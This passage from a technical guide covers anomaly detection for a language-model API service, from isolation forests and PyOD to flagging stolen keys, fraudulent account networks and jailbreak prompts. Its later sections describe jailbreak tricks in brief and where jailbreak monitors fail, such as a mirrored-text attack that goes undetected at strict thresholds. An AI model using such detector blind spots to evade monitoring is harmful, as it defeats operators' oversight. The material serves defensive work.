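To score a key, the operator runs it down every tree and counts the cuts along its path. If the path ends in a branch that still holds several training keys, the algorithm adds an estimate of the cuts it would have taken to separate them. The average path length over all trees is E[h], and the anomaly score is

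s = 2^(−E[h] ÷ c(n))

where n is the number of keys in each sample and

c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1) ÷ n

H(i) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/i, or about ln(i) + 0.5772. c(n) is the average depth of an unsuccessful search in a binary search tree of n items, used here as the expected path length for a typical key. For n = 256, H(255) is about 6.12, so c is 12.24 − 1.99, or about 10.2. A key with an average path of 10.2 cuts scores 0.5, and one with an average path of 4 cuts scores 2^(−4 ÷ 10.2), or 0.76. The score approaches 1 as the path gets shorter.

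Outliers have short paths because random cuts tend to fall into wide gaps. Suppose that the busiest key in a sample sends 10,000 requests and no other key sends more than 2,500. A random cut on request count separates the busiest key from all the others about 75 per cent of the time. If each cut uses one of six features, picked at random, the chance that the first cut isolates that key on request count is about 12.5 per cent.

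Multiplying a column by a constant does not affect the forest, because it scales both the gap and the range by the same factor. Taking logarithms shrinks the gap between 2,500 and 10,000 to 15 per cent of the range from 1 to 10,000, and the chance of isolating the busy key with the first cut falls to 2.5 per cent. Many operators would welcome this, since otherwise their largest customer might top the list every day.

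Training takes little compute, since 100 trees of 256 keys each use only 25,600 rows, counting repeats. The score doesn't come with a reason, but an analyst who wants to know why a key scored 0.76 can start by listing the features with the largest robust z-scores in that key's row.

### Masking and swamping

The 40 fraudulent accounts are harder to detect than a single odd key. Their rows are nearly identical, so they form a small, dense cluster, and cuts that separate the cluster from the other customers leave its members together. Isolating each member takes further cuts, which lengthen its path and lower its score, an effect known as masking.

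Smaller samples weaken the masking. Suppose three cuts separate the group of 40 from the other keys. Separating one member from the other 39 then takes c(40), or about 6.6, further cuts on average. A random sample of 256 keys contains only about five of the 40 (256 × 40 ÷ 2,000 = 5.1), and separating one of those five from the rest of the group takes c(5), or about 2.6, further cuts on average.

| Keys used for each tree | c(n) | Lone outlier: path and score | Member of the group: path and score |
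|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 14.4 | 3.0 cuts, 0.87 | 9.6 cuts, 0.63 |
| A sample of 256 | 10.2 | 3.0 cuts, 0.82 | 5.6 cuts, 0.69 |

With the smaller sample, accomplices lower a fraudulent account's score about half as much. A sample of 64 keys would contain one member of the group on average, but it may be too small to represent the normal customers.

Another remedy is to fit the forest on a month of data from before the group appeared. A new fraudulent account then reaches a nearly empty branch after about three cuts and scores as high as a lone outlier. This stops working once the operator refits the forest on data that includes the group.

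*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) measured masking on real tables by duplicating the anomalies in the training and test data. When each anomaly appeared six times, the AUROC of unsupervised methods fell by a median of 16.43 per cent, while that of methods trained with labeled anomalies hardly changed. Exact copies are an extreme case, but accounts run by the same script may be nearly identical.

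Swamping is the opposite error, in which normal records receive high scores because they lie close to anomalies. A debt-collection firm that sends genuine payment reminders would have a row much like the fraudsters', so cuts that isolate the fraudsters may also isolate the firm. Smaller samples also help with swamping, because they leave fewer rows where the two kinds of account overlap. They can't help if the firm and the fraudsters have the same values in every column, in which case the operator needs another feature, such as account age.

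### Slanted cuts and irrelevant features

Each cut in a standard isolation forest uses one feature, so on a plot of two features every cut is horizontal or vertical. Hariri and colleagues show the problem this causes with two clusters of points, centred at (0, 10) and (10, 0). Cuts concentrate in the rows and columns that the clusters occupy. These bands also cross near (0, 0) and (10, 10), and the forest gives low anomaly scores there even though those areas contain no data. Hariri and colleagues call these areas "ghost" clusters.

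An account table could easily have this shape if small offices send a few long documents and chatbots send many short questions. An account whose stolen key is used to send many long documents would then land in a ghost cluster, because its number of requests is normal for a chatbot and their length is normal for an office.

Hariri and colleagues propose the extended isolation forest, which uses slanted cuts. The algorithm draws a random direction **n**, with one number per feature from a normal distribution, and a random point **p** within the range of the data. A row **x** goes left if (**x** − **p**) · **n** ≤ 0 and right otherwise. Suppose that, after scaling, a typical office is at (−1, 1) for requests and tokens, a typical chatbot at (1, −1) and the thief at (2, 2). With **p** = (1, 1) and **n** = (0.8, 0.6), the dot product is −1.6 for the office, −1.2 for the chatbot and 1.4 for the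 thief, so a single cut separates the thief from the other two. A cut on requests alone at zero would leave the thief with the chatbot.

To compare the two forests, Hariri and colleagues trained each on 2,000 artificial points and then scored them together with 200 added anomalies.

| Shape of the normal data | AUROC, standard | AUROC, extended | Average precision, standard | Average precision, extended |
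|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster | 0.919 | 0.999 | 0.800 | 0.999 |
| Two clusters | 0.869 | 0.999 | 0.303 | 0.997 |
| Sine wave | 0.809 | 0.924 | 0.430 | 0.504 |

The test shapes were chosen to expose the standard forest's weakness, so the extended forest's gains on an account table will probably be smaller. Computing time did not differ appreciably between the two. On real tables, the extended forest's results vary widely. *Isolation forests* (2021) reports AUROCs of 1.00 on the Musk dataset and 0.61 on SpamBase, a collection of word and character frequencies from e-mails. Replacing path length with a score based on the density of points raised the SpamBase result to 0.70, so slanted cuts alone are not enough for every dataset.

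Slanted cuts also make scaling important again, because each cut adds several features together. Hariri and colleagues suggest using fewer features in each cut when one feature has a far wider range than the others. With one feature per cut, the method is the standard isolation forest.

Irrelevant features weaken both kinds of forest. Adding six columns unrelated to abuse lowers the chance of isolating the busy key with the first cut from 12.5 to 6.25 per cent. In ADBench, Han and colleagues added columns of random noise, up to half of all features, and found that methods without labels could lose up to 10 per cent of their AUROC. *Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* (2026) proposes giving features unequal importance by tilting the cuts so that unusual values in some columns isolate a row sooner than unusual values in others. An operator could use this to give the refusal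 rate more weight than the number of models, but would have to choose the weights without labeled cases to check them against.

### Forests for continuous streams

A nightly table is too slow if a thief can do the damage in three hours. Two related methods update with every new record. Half-space trees split randomly chosen features at the middle of their range, so the operator can build the trees before any data arrives. The method counts how many recent records fall into each branch and gives a high score to a record that lands in a nearly empty one. After every few hundred records, the new counts replace the old ones. River, an open-source Python library for streaming data, includes half-space trees.

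A random cut forest keeps a sample of recent records in its trees, inserting each new one and deleting the oldest. It picks features to cut in proportion to their range, so a column that barely varies receives few cuts, and rescaling a feature changes how often it is cut. A record's score depends on how many other records would move up the tree if that record, or a whole branch containing it, were removed. This helps with masking. If five of the fraudulent accounts share a branch and the opposite branch holds 251 normal accounts, removing all five would move 251 accounts, or about 50 for each one removed. Removing only one might give a score of just 1 or 2, because its closest neighbours are the other fraudulent accounts. The algorithm calculates this ratio for every branch on the path from the record to the root and keeps the highest value. The Python package `rrcf` implements it.

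Like the self-updating baselines in the previous section, both methods gradually adapt to abuse, so the operator should keep a fixed older baseline as well.

### Four other detectors

**Nearest-neighbour distance** scores each row by its distance to the k-th closest other row. The choice of k determines how large a group the method can detect. In a group of 40 similar fraudulent accounts, each has 39 close neighbours, so they all look normal with k = 5. With k = 50, the 50th neighbour must lie outside the group, so all 40 accounts get high scores, but so would a legitimate cluster of 30 hospitals with unusual usage. Comparing all pairs is easy for a table of 2,000 keys, which has about 2 million, but 200,000 individual requests would have 20 billion and require an approximate search.

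**The local outlier factor (LOF)** compares the density around a row with the density around its neighbours. Suppose small offices are typically 0.1 apart and one office is 0.5 from its nearest neighbours. Its area is about a fifth as dense as theirs, so its LOF is about 5. Customers with large batch jobs vary more and are typically 1.0 apart, so one that is 1.2 from its neighbours has an LOF of about 1.2. Nearest-neighbour distance would rank the batch customer as more unusual than the office, but LOF reverses the order. If the group of fraudulent accounts is larger than k, LOF misses them because each one is in an area as dense as its neighbours', which gives a value near 1.

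**ECOD**, a method from 2022, measures how extreme each value is within its own column. If 1 per cent of keys send at least as many requests as a given key, and 5 per cent have prompts at least as long, the two features contribute −ln(0.01) + −ln(0.05), or 4.6 + 3.0. The method computes one sum for high values, one for low values and one using the longer tail of each column, then keeps the largest. ECOD needs almost no tuning, and the analyst can see how much each column contributed. Han and colleagues found it among the fastest methods in their comparison. Because it treats columns separately, it misses a thief who sends many long documents if neither the number of requests nor the prompt length is rare by itself.

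**A one-class support vector machine (SVM)** draws a boundary around the training data. It measures the similarity of two rows as exp(−γ × distance²), which is 1 for identical rows and approaches 0 as the distance grows. A new row's score depends on its weighted similarity to some of the training rows, called support vectors. The setting ν limits the share of training rows outside the boundary, so ν = 0.01 allows at most 20 of the 2,000 keys. The result depends heavily on γ. If γ is too large, the boundary shrinks to small regions around individual customers, and if it is too small, the boundary includes the empty space between groups.

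### How the detectors compare in ADBench

ADBench tests 30 algorithms on 57 datasets, including 47 existing ones and 10 that Han and colleagues made from images and text. Fourteen of the algorithms use no labels, seven use a few, and nine are ordinary supervised classifiers. Each algorithm ran three times on each dataset with its default settings, training on 70 per cent of the data and scoring the other 30 per cent.

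None of the 14 unsupervised methods was statistically better than all the others. CBLOF, a clustering-based variant of LOF, had the best average AUROC, but its lead over most of the others could be due to chance. Two neural networks, DeepSVDD and DAGMM, did worse than the older, simpler methods. Han and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training and tuning them without labels.

The methods differed more when Han and colleagues created one type of anomaly at a time. They fitted a statistical model to the normal rows of a real dataset, then altered the model to generate anomalies.

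| Type of anomaly | How Han and colleagues generated it | Possible example in the account table | Best unsupervised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Spread each cluster out more widely | An office whose prompts are much longer than other offices' | LOF |
| Global | Drew values at random from slightly more than the full range | A key with extreme values in several columns | Nearest-neighbour distance |
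| Dependency | Removed the relationships between features | A key with many requests and long prompts | Nearest-neighbour distance |
| Clustered | Moved whole clusters by multiplying their average by five | The 40 fraudulent accounts | One-class SVM |

LOF did poorly on clustered anomalies. The one-class SVM did well on them, but this may not carry over to the example service, because the generated clusters were far from the normal data. The service's fraudsters send about as many requests as an average customer and differ mainly in prompt similarity.

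Most methods designed for partial labels beat the best unsupervised method with only 1 per cent of the anomalies in the training data labelled, and most supervised classifiers did so at 10 per cent. For the example service, 10 per cent would be four confirmed accounts out of 40. Labels helped most with clustered anomalies, because a few examples represent the whole group. For each of the other three types, most methods with partial labels did worse than the best unsupervised detector for that type. An operator could therefore use an unsupervised detector to find the first few members of a group, have an analyst confirm them, and then train a classifier to find the rest.

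ADBench includes datasets on fraud, health, speech and many other subjects, but none on LLM accounts. Its results can help an operator choose a method for a particular kind of anomaly, but not estimate how many fraudulent accounts that method would find.

### PyOD

The usual starting point in Python is PyOD (Python Outlier Detection), an open-source library whose two leaders also worked on ADBench. Version 3.6.9 has 61 detectors for tables, time series, graphs, text, images and audio. They include the standard isolation forest, nearest-neighbour distance, LOF, ECOD and the one-class SVM. The list doesn't include the extended isolation forest, for which Hariri and colleagues published their own package, `eif`.

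The detectors share the same commands, so an operator can replace one with another by changing a line or two. `fit` learns from the table, `decision_function` gives each new row an anomaly score, with higher scores for stranger rows, and `predict` turns scores into yes-or-no labels. The labels depend on an assumed share of anomalies, which the operator should not leave at its default. In scikit-learn, the general machine-learning library, the isolation forest gives stranger rows lower scores, which is easy to overlook when moving code to or from it.

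PyOD 3 also includes ADEngine, which examines a table, chooses and runs detectors, and compares the results. Coding agents such as Claude Code can operate it through an add-on, and other agents can call ten of its functions through a server. This may save time for a team without a specialist, but operators should check what customer data an outside model will receive before letting it investigate the account table.

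In July 2026 PyOD fixed a security flaw in how it loads saved detectors. These are Python pickle or joblib files, which can run hidden code when opened. PyOD's loading functions, `load()` and `compat_load()`, checked a file only after opening it, when any hidden code had already run. Anyone able to replace the file that a nightly scoring job loads could have taken over that job. NVD's *CVE-2026-15529 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists versions up to 3.6.1 as affected. OSV's *CVE-2026-15529* (2026), from an open database of software flaws, rates the severity as medium, at 5.3 out of 10.

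According to the PyOD release notes, since version 3.6.2 both functions load a file only if the caller adds `trusted=True`. Older scripts that load files the operator saved also fail until someone adds the setting. According to PyOD's *Model Save and Load*, the setting is only the caller's statement that the file came from a trusted source, and PyOD doesn't scan the file for harmful code.

Old files can fail to load for harmless reasons too. Version 1.3 of scikit-learn changed how it stores trees, so forests saved with earlier versions may not load. PyOD can repair the most common case but recommends refitting as the lasting fix. Refitting on a table of 2,000 rows is quick, so the example service could keep the training tables and rebuild a detector when needed, if its privacy rules allow it.

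### Coordinated accounts

The largest published cases of coordinated accounts involve distillation, or training one model on another model's outputs. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns that collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges over the whole period, fewer than the example service's online shop sends in a day. Detectors that score each account's volume separately could miss many of these accounts.

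Anthropic names several signals that link accounts to one another. It doesn't publish the formulas behind its detectors, but an operator could turn the signals into columns such as these:

| Signal that Anthropic names | Possible column for each key |
|---|---|
| Synchronised traffic and coordinated timing | Highest correlation between its hourly requests and those of another key |
| Shared payment methods | Number of other keys with the same payment card |
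| Variations of one prompt across many accounts | Share of its prompts with a near-copy under another key |
| Large volume in a few narrow areas | Share of its requests on its most common topic |
| IP addresses and other request metadata | Number of other keys with the same address or client software |

Comparisons between keys are harder to evade than averages within one key. Anthropic reports that one network reselling access managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customer requests. If the fraudsters at the example service did the same, and half of each account's 90 requests were ordinary questions, only a quarter of the prompt pairs would consist of two payment reminders. With a similarity of 0.88 for those pairs and 0.2 for all others, the account's average would fall to 0.37, close to the accounting firm's 0.35. The account's 45 payment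 reminders would still have near-copies under the other 39 keys.

Once the operator has linked the accounts, it can add their rows together and score the group as a single customer. The 40 accounts become one row with 3,600 requests a day, so they can no longer mask one another. The example service should require at least two signals before linking two keys, since unrelated customers may share an address through an office network or a VPN.

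Grouping accounts also changes how the operator responds. Anthropic found that when it banned one account in such a network, a new one took its place. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes using metadata and signs of irregular activity to identify accounts in these networks. The company then tries to trace them to a specific organisation and act against them all together, instead of banning them individually.

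The February account gives no false positive rate for these signals, and honest customers can match several of them. For example, a web agency that runs chatbots for 40 restaurants may pay for every key with one card, give every chatbot the same instructions, and have traffic rise on all 40 at lunchtime. Before blocking such a group, an analyst would have to read some of the prompts or call the agency.

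## Outlier detection on the meaning of prompts and outputs

Prompt similarity, one of the account features in the previous section, reduces a day's text to a single number. That number can show that a customer keeps asking for the same thing, but not that the customer has started asking for something new. Suppose the thief with the accounting firm's key kept to office hours and 100 requests a day. The clearest sign of theft would then be that the firm's account had started requesting translations.

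Detecting such a change usually takes two steps. An embedding model converts each prompt or output into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and an outlier detector then scores the embedding like a row in a table.

### From text to anomaly score

PyOD combines the two steps in a class called `EmbeddingOD`. According to PyOD's *Text and Image Detectors*, it works as follows:

1. An encoder, which can be any embedding model, converts each text into a list of numbers, or coordinates.
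2. A scaling step gives every coordinate a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. If the operator asks for it, principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the coordinates with a smaller set of combinations that keep most of the variation.
4. A PyOD detector scores the result. The default is LUNAR, which is based on nearest neighbours.

There are three presets for text. The `fast` preset combines MiniLM, a small encoder that returns 384 numbers per text, with nearest-neighbour distance. The `balanced` preset uses a 768-number encoder with LUNAR, and `best` uses LUNAR with OpenAI's large embedding model, which returns 3,072 numbers. The first two need no outside service, but `best` sends every text to OpenAI, which the operator's customers may not have agreed to.

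By default, `EmbeddingOD` sets its threshold so that a tenth of the training texts score above it. If new prompts resemble the training texts, the example service would get about 20,000 alerts a day.

Repeated texts in the training data can make a detector flag ordinary new texts. The sample code in PyOD's *Layer 1* trains a nearest-neighbour detector on four sentences about company finances, each repeated 40 times. Every training sentence has 39 identical neighbours, so its score is practically zero. The threshold is therefore also practically zero, and the detector flags any new sentence, even an ordinary one about company finances. Real logs contain many templates, so the operator should remove duplicates before training.

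The operator must also choose which text to embed. Many encoders read only the beginning of a long text, and BERT, an early and still common one, stops at 512 tokens. The online shop's 1,240-token input begins with its standing instructions, so an embedding of the whole input might cover only those instructions and be identical for every shopper. Embedding only the newest message avoids this.

The choice of baseline matters at least as much. The example service's 6 million prompts from September surely include many translations, so a detector trained on the full set would not flag 400 more. The accounting firm's own 2,200 or so prompts from that month are a much narrower baseline, and the translations would lie far outside it. A small office with ten requests a week has too few prompts for its own baseline and would have to share one with similar customers.

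The same approach works for outputs. The shop's assistant normally writes about orders, parcels and returns, so an answer about explosives would be far from its baseline even if the customer had disguised the request. The damaged copy of the main model would be harder to catch this way, because its slightly shorter and worse answers still mean roughly what they should.

### How LUNAR scores a text

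LUNAR (2022) trains a small neural network to combine the distances to all k nearest training texts, whereas nearest-neighbour distance uses only the k-th. PyOD uses five neighbours by default.

Suppose that the distances for three new prompts under the accounting firm's key are these:

| Prompt | Distances to the five nearest training texts |
|---|---|
| A question about sales tax | 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 |
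| A translation of a menu | 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 |
| A request that one employee made once before | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 |

In PyOD's default version, the network gives each distance a weight, and the weights add up to 1. With weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, the weighted sums are 0.31 for the tax question, 0.98 for the translation and 0.88 for the repeated request. A final rescaling turns the sums into anomaly scores. The network computes the weights from the distances, so they aren't fixed, and the network could learn to give more weight to a single close match.

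LUNAR generates artificial anomalies so that it can learn the weights without real examples of anomalies. Some are random points within the range of the data, and others are real training texts with noise added to some of their coordinates. The network then learns to give low scores to the real texts and high scores to the artificial points.

The network receives only distances, not directions, so a prompt about tax evasion and one about gardening get the same score if they are equally far from the firm's usual prompts.

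### Results on news, reviews and spam

*NLP-ADBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 methods on eight text datasets. Sixteen pair one of eight detectors with embeddings from either BERT or OpenAI's large model. The other three are end-to-end methods, which work on the text directly. Each method was trained on 70 per cent of the normal texts and tested on the remaining normal texts and all the anomalies.

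The datasets were made for sorting texts into categories. To turn them into tests of anomaly detection, Li and colleagues labelled one category anomalous and removed most of its texts. In AG News, a collection of news summaries, world news is the anomaly, while sport, business and technology are normal. The table shows AUROC for five of the datasets.

| Method | AG News | Yelp reviews | Film reviews | E-mail spam | SMS spam |
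|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI + LUNAR | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| OpenAI + LOF | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| OpenAI + ECOD | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| OpenAI + isolation forest | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| BERT + LUNAR | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| DATE (end-to-end) | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

LUNAR with OpenAI embeddings was the best method on five of the eight datasets. It did poorly on SMS spam, where DATE was far ahead. DATE replaces some words in normal texts and trains a network to spot the replacements, so it becomes sensitive to individual words that don't fit. Spam messages are full of these, such as premium phone numbers, odd abbreviations and urgent demands to call. Li and colleagues found that DATE did well on short texts with obvious marker words, while embeddings did better where the anomalies differ in subject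 from the normal texts.

The gap on SMS spam is clearer in average precision. Anomalies make up about 10 per cent of that test set, so random ranking would score about 0.10. LUNAR scored 0.16 and DATE 0.61.

The isolation forest did little better than guessing on AG News because each of its cuts uses a single coordinate, and the subject of a text affects many coordinates slightly. Suppose that each of the 3,072 coordinates has a standard deviation of 1 among normal texts, and that texts on a new subject are shifted by 0.2 in each. Ranking texts by how far one coordinate lies from its mean would give an AUROC of about 0.51. If the coordinates are independent, ranking texts by their distance from the centre using all coordinates would give about 0.86.

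A path through one isolation forest tree has at most eight cuts, so 100 trees use at most 800 of the 3,072 coordinates to score a text. LUNAR and LOF use all 3,072 in every distance they compute. ECOD treats coordinates separately, as the isolation forest does, but adds up the evidence from all of them, which may be why it reached 0.76 on AG News.

### Cost and choice of embedding model

Embedding takes most of the processing time. On AG News, Li and colleagues measured 0.38 seconds per text for LUNAR with OpenAI embeddings, including 0.27 seconds for the embedding. At that rate, 200,000 prompts processed one after another would take about 21 hours. LUNAR with BERT embeddings took 0.08 seconds per text, or about four and a half hours for the same prompts, but had a lower AUROC.

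When Li and colleagues reduced the OpenAI embeddings to 768 coordinates, LOF's AUROC on AG News fell from 0.90 to 0.80 and LUNAR's from 0.91 to 0.89. The total time per text also rose for both. PyOD recommends PCA for embeddings of more than 1,000 coordinates when the detector is nearest-neighbour distance or LOF, but an operator should compare the results with and without it first.

*TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared more encoders, pairing eight embedding models with eight PyOD detectors on six datasets of spam, fake news and offensive language. The detectors ran on data that already contained about 3 per cent anomalies, so in that respect the setup is closer to a real log. On e-mail spam, the small MiniLM reached an AUROC of 0.963, and OpenAI's large model reached 0.964 at best. MiniLM did much worse on harder datasets.

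With default settings, the most reliable detectors in the comparison were nearest-neighbour distance and INNE. INNE is a relative of the isolation forest that isolates points with spheres instead of cuts, so it uses every coordinate. Its good results support the explanation of the forest's weakness. The results also raise a doubt about PyOD's default, LUNAR, which PyOD chose because it performed best in tests by Li and colleagues. Those tests did not include plain nearest-neighbour distance.

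Xiao and Fan (2026) found in *Text-ADBench* that the quality of the embedding largely determines how well anomalies are detected. With embeddings from large language models, detectors based on deep learning were no better than nearest-neighbour distance or a one-class SVM. The comparison covers 33 embeddings of each dataset, made with different models and ways of averaging over a text's tokens. They also found that scores follow a regular pattern across methods and datasets, so a few measurements can predict the others. An operator with labelled examples could therefore test only a handful of combinations of embedding and detector.

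No embedding model wins everywhere, and an operator can't know in advance which one suits a particular log. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Perspective*, respond by using several at once. Their method, MCA², trains a separate autoencoder for each embedding model on normal texts only. An autoencoder can compress and reconstruct familiar inputs well but unfamiliar ones badly. MCA² combines two measurements for each embedding model:

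- the reconstruction error, which is the squared difference between the embedding and its reconstruction
- the disagreement with the other models, which is −ln(p), averaged over those models, where p measures how well two compressed versions of the same text match each other compared with those of other texts

The disagreement is 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1. Another small network sets each embedding model's weight for each text. Liu and colleagues report better results than existing methods on ten datasets. However, every prompt needs several embeddings, and embedding is already the slowest step.

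### Unfamiliar texts and harmful texts

None of this research used logs from a language model, and most of the anomalies in the tests by Li and colleagues are harmless, such as entertainment news among other BBC articles, newspaper articles about food, expressions of fear, and negative reviews. One of the texts treated as anomalous in AG News reports that US stocks should open slightly higher. A high AUROC on such data shows that a detector can recognise an unfamiliar subject or style. PyOD likewise describes anomalies as texts that "differ in topic or style", and its examples are the erupting volcano and the alien signals.

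The datasets that Cao and colleagues used are more closely related to harmful content, and the results vary by type of harm. The best AUROC was 0.95 on fake news about COVID-19, but only 0.64 on hate speech and 0.56 on a collection of offensive tweets. In plots of the embeddings, spam forms tight clusters away from normal messages, while hate speech is scattered among them, which may explain why hate speech is harder to detect. A hateful tweet about politics shares its subject and most of its vocabulary with thousands of harmless ones.

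For the example service, embedding detectors are therefore a good choice for catching the stolen key, where the change of subject is the evidence. They are much less suited to catching the fraudulent payment reminders, because a service with 2,000 customers receives many genuine ones.

### Jailbreak prompts as outliers

A jailbreak prompt is written to make a model break its rules, for example by wrapping a forbidden request in a story or a puzzle. New tricks appear all the time, so a detector that needs no examples of them would be valuable. Much of the recent work on such detectors concerns vision-language models, which accept images as well as text.

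*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) first tests detectors fitted on 414 harmless inputs from MM-Vet v2, a set of questions about images. The test data were the remaining fifth of that set and three collections of attacks. The best detectors used hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally while reading its input, rather than ordinary embeddings. Operators can obtain hidden states only from models they run themselves.

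One detector measured the Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the harmless inputs,

D = √((**x** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**))

where **x** is the new input, **μ** is the average of the training inputs and **Σ** is their covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. A deviation in a direction where harmless inputs hardly vary therefore counts for more. This reached an AUROC of 0.994 with hidden states from the middle layer of LLaVA, an open model, and 0.977 with embeddings from a separate model. Nearest-neighbour distance reached 0.964 and 0.887.

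In the tests behind these scores, the harmless questions came from the same dataset as the training questions and the attacks came from other datasets, so a detector could score well by recognising the dataset. The researchers therefore retested JailDAM, an earlier detector that also trains only on harmless inputs, and added harmless data of a kind it had not seen, including questions about medical images.

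| JailDAM | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harmless inputs only | 0.91 | 95% | 98% |
| With unfamiliar harmless inputs | 0.71 | 57% | 95% |

Recall hardly changed, so JailDAM still flagged nearly all the attacks. It also flagged many of the new harmless inputs, and 43 per cent of its alerts were false. If a hospital signed up with the example service, many of its harmless prompts would likewise be flagged on the first day.

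The proposed remedy compares each input with both known attacks and harmless inputs. In the nearest-neighbour version, the score is the distance to the 50th closest harmless example minus the distance to the 50th closest attack. Suppose an X-ray question and a new attack are both 0.8 from the harmless examples, but the question is 1.2 from the known attacks and the new attack is 0.3 from them. A one-class detector gives both inputs the same score, while this method gives the question −0.4 and the attack 0.5. Adding this idea to JailDAM raised its AUROC from 0.79 to 0.92 on a test that mixed many kinds of harmless input with a type of attack missing from the training data.

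The version with Mahalanobis distance reached 0.99 on LLaVA after the researchers trained a small network to separate harmless inputs from attacks in the hidden states. At the thresholds they used, however, their two detectors flagged between 10 and 15 per cent of harmless inputs on that model. Both also failed to detect attacks spread over several turns of a conversation until they were given examples. Five to ten were enough, and an operator could realistically collect that many, but the method then requires labelled anomalies.

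### A detector that tolerated unfamiliar inputs

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, found no such confusion in their detector. First, a simple classifier for each layer of the model uses the hidden state to estimate how likely the input is to be unsafe, which reduces thousands of numbers per layer to one. Then an autoencoder, trained on 320 safe inputs, tries to reconstruct this list of estimates, and the reconstruction error is the anomaly score. The AUROC, averaged over six kinds of attack, was between 0.97 and 0.98 on three models.

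To test unfamiliar inputs, Liang and colleagues scored harmless exam questions on art, computer science and mathematics. On LLaVA, these averaged 0.03, 0.10 and 0.11 respectively, compared with 0.10 for the usual harmless test data and 0.48 to 0.90 for the different attacks. Judging by the reported averages and standard deviations, only a few per cent of the exam questions would exceed their LLaVA threshold of 0.25.

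The two findings can be reconciled. The first-stage classifiers learn from 100 pairs of safe and openly harmful prompts, which include no jailbreaks. A question about Renaissance painting may be far from this training data in subject, but the classifiers keep only how unsafe it appears and discard most of what makes it unusual. JailDAM uses general-purpose embeddings, in which a change of subject remains visible. The tests also differ, since Liang and colleagues compared scores on three groups of exam subjects and did not include medical images.

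Their detector misses many attacks at strict thresholds. When it could flag only 1 per cent of harmless inputs, its average recall was 49 per cent on LLaVA, 76 per cent on Qwen2.5-VL and 72 per cent on CogVLM. For one attack, which hides the request in mirrored text and a scrambled word list, recall was zero on all three models even though the AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.96. Many of these attacks scored higher than most harmless inputs but lower than the top 1 per cent of them. In one example from Liang and colleagues, a harmless request to write Python code that reproduces a figure scored higher than such an attack.

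Studies of text-only models also suggest that results depend heavily on the harmless examples. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) describes a detector that follows how a model's uncertainty changes from layer to layer. It separated harmful prompts from everyday assistant requests better than from the harmless prompts in the JailbreakBench test set, which deliberately touch on sensitive subjects. One of these is a request for an e-mail asking a user for login credentials, and either a security trainer or a fraudster might make that request.

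*False Sense of Security* (2025) argues that the near-perfect accuracy earlier studies reported for classifiers on hidden states is too optimistic, because those studies tested on data from the same sources as the training data. Liang and colleagues partly answer this objection: they replaced their source of harmful training prompts with another and got almost the same AUROC on all three models.

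### Matching against known bad prompts

An operator can also flag prompts that are close to known attacks, instead of prompts that are far from normal ones. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026) embeds a collection of 13,811 malicious English prompts with a multilingual model and scores each new prompt by its highest cosine similarity to any prompt in the collection. Cosine similarity is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The method needs no training and no access to the model it protects.

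They tested it on four collections of safe and unsafe prompts. The results below are for English prompts.

| Test data | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| safe-guard-prompt-injection | 0.99 | 92% |
| prompt-injection-safety | 0.83 | 26% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.62 | 23% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.62 | 3% |

The first two collections consist mostly of attacks that follow standard templates, while the other two are more varied. Translating the prompts into Russian, Chinese or Arabic lowered recall on the first collection to between 79 and 88 per cent, but the method can still recognise a familiar attack in another language. On Aegis 2.0, recall stayed below 7 per cent in every language.

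Adding more known attacks also produces more false positives. In a test with a far looser threshold, using the full collection instead of a quarter of it raised recall on English prompts from 95 to 98 per cent and the false positive rate from 63 to 80 per cent. The score is a maximum, so adding an attack to the collection can raise it but never lower it, whether the prompt being scored is harmless or malicious.

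A one-class detector can wrongly flag a customer who starts writing in Basque, while matching probably won't, because the customer's prompts are unlikely to resemble a known attack. But matching can miss a new kind of attack that is unlike anything in the collection, even if a one-class detector would flag it as far from normal prompts. Matching works best when the operator has a specific text to look for. Once an analyst at the example service has confirmed one fraudulent payment reminder, a search for close matches under other keys should find most of the rest.

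Both methods classify a prompt by its content, whereas the monitor tested in *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) classifies it by its effect on a model. At a 1 per cent false positive rate, the monitor identified 95.9 per cent of the jailbreaks that led to harmful outputs and 81.5 per cent of all jailbreak attempts. It doesn't depend on the prompt's wording, so it can recognise unfamiliar kinds of attack. However, it repeats the mistakes of the filter that decides whether an output is harmful, and some of its false alarms came from harmless answers that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged.

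### Clustering conversations

Each of the fraudsters' 3,600 daily payment reminders has thousands of close neighbours, so a detector that looks for isolated texts gives it a low score. Clustering instead divides all the texts into groups, and an analyst can then check which groups are new or growing.

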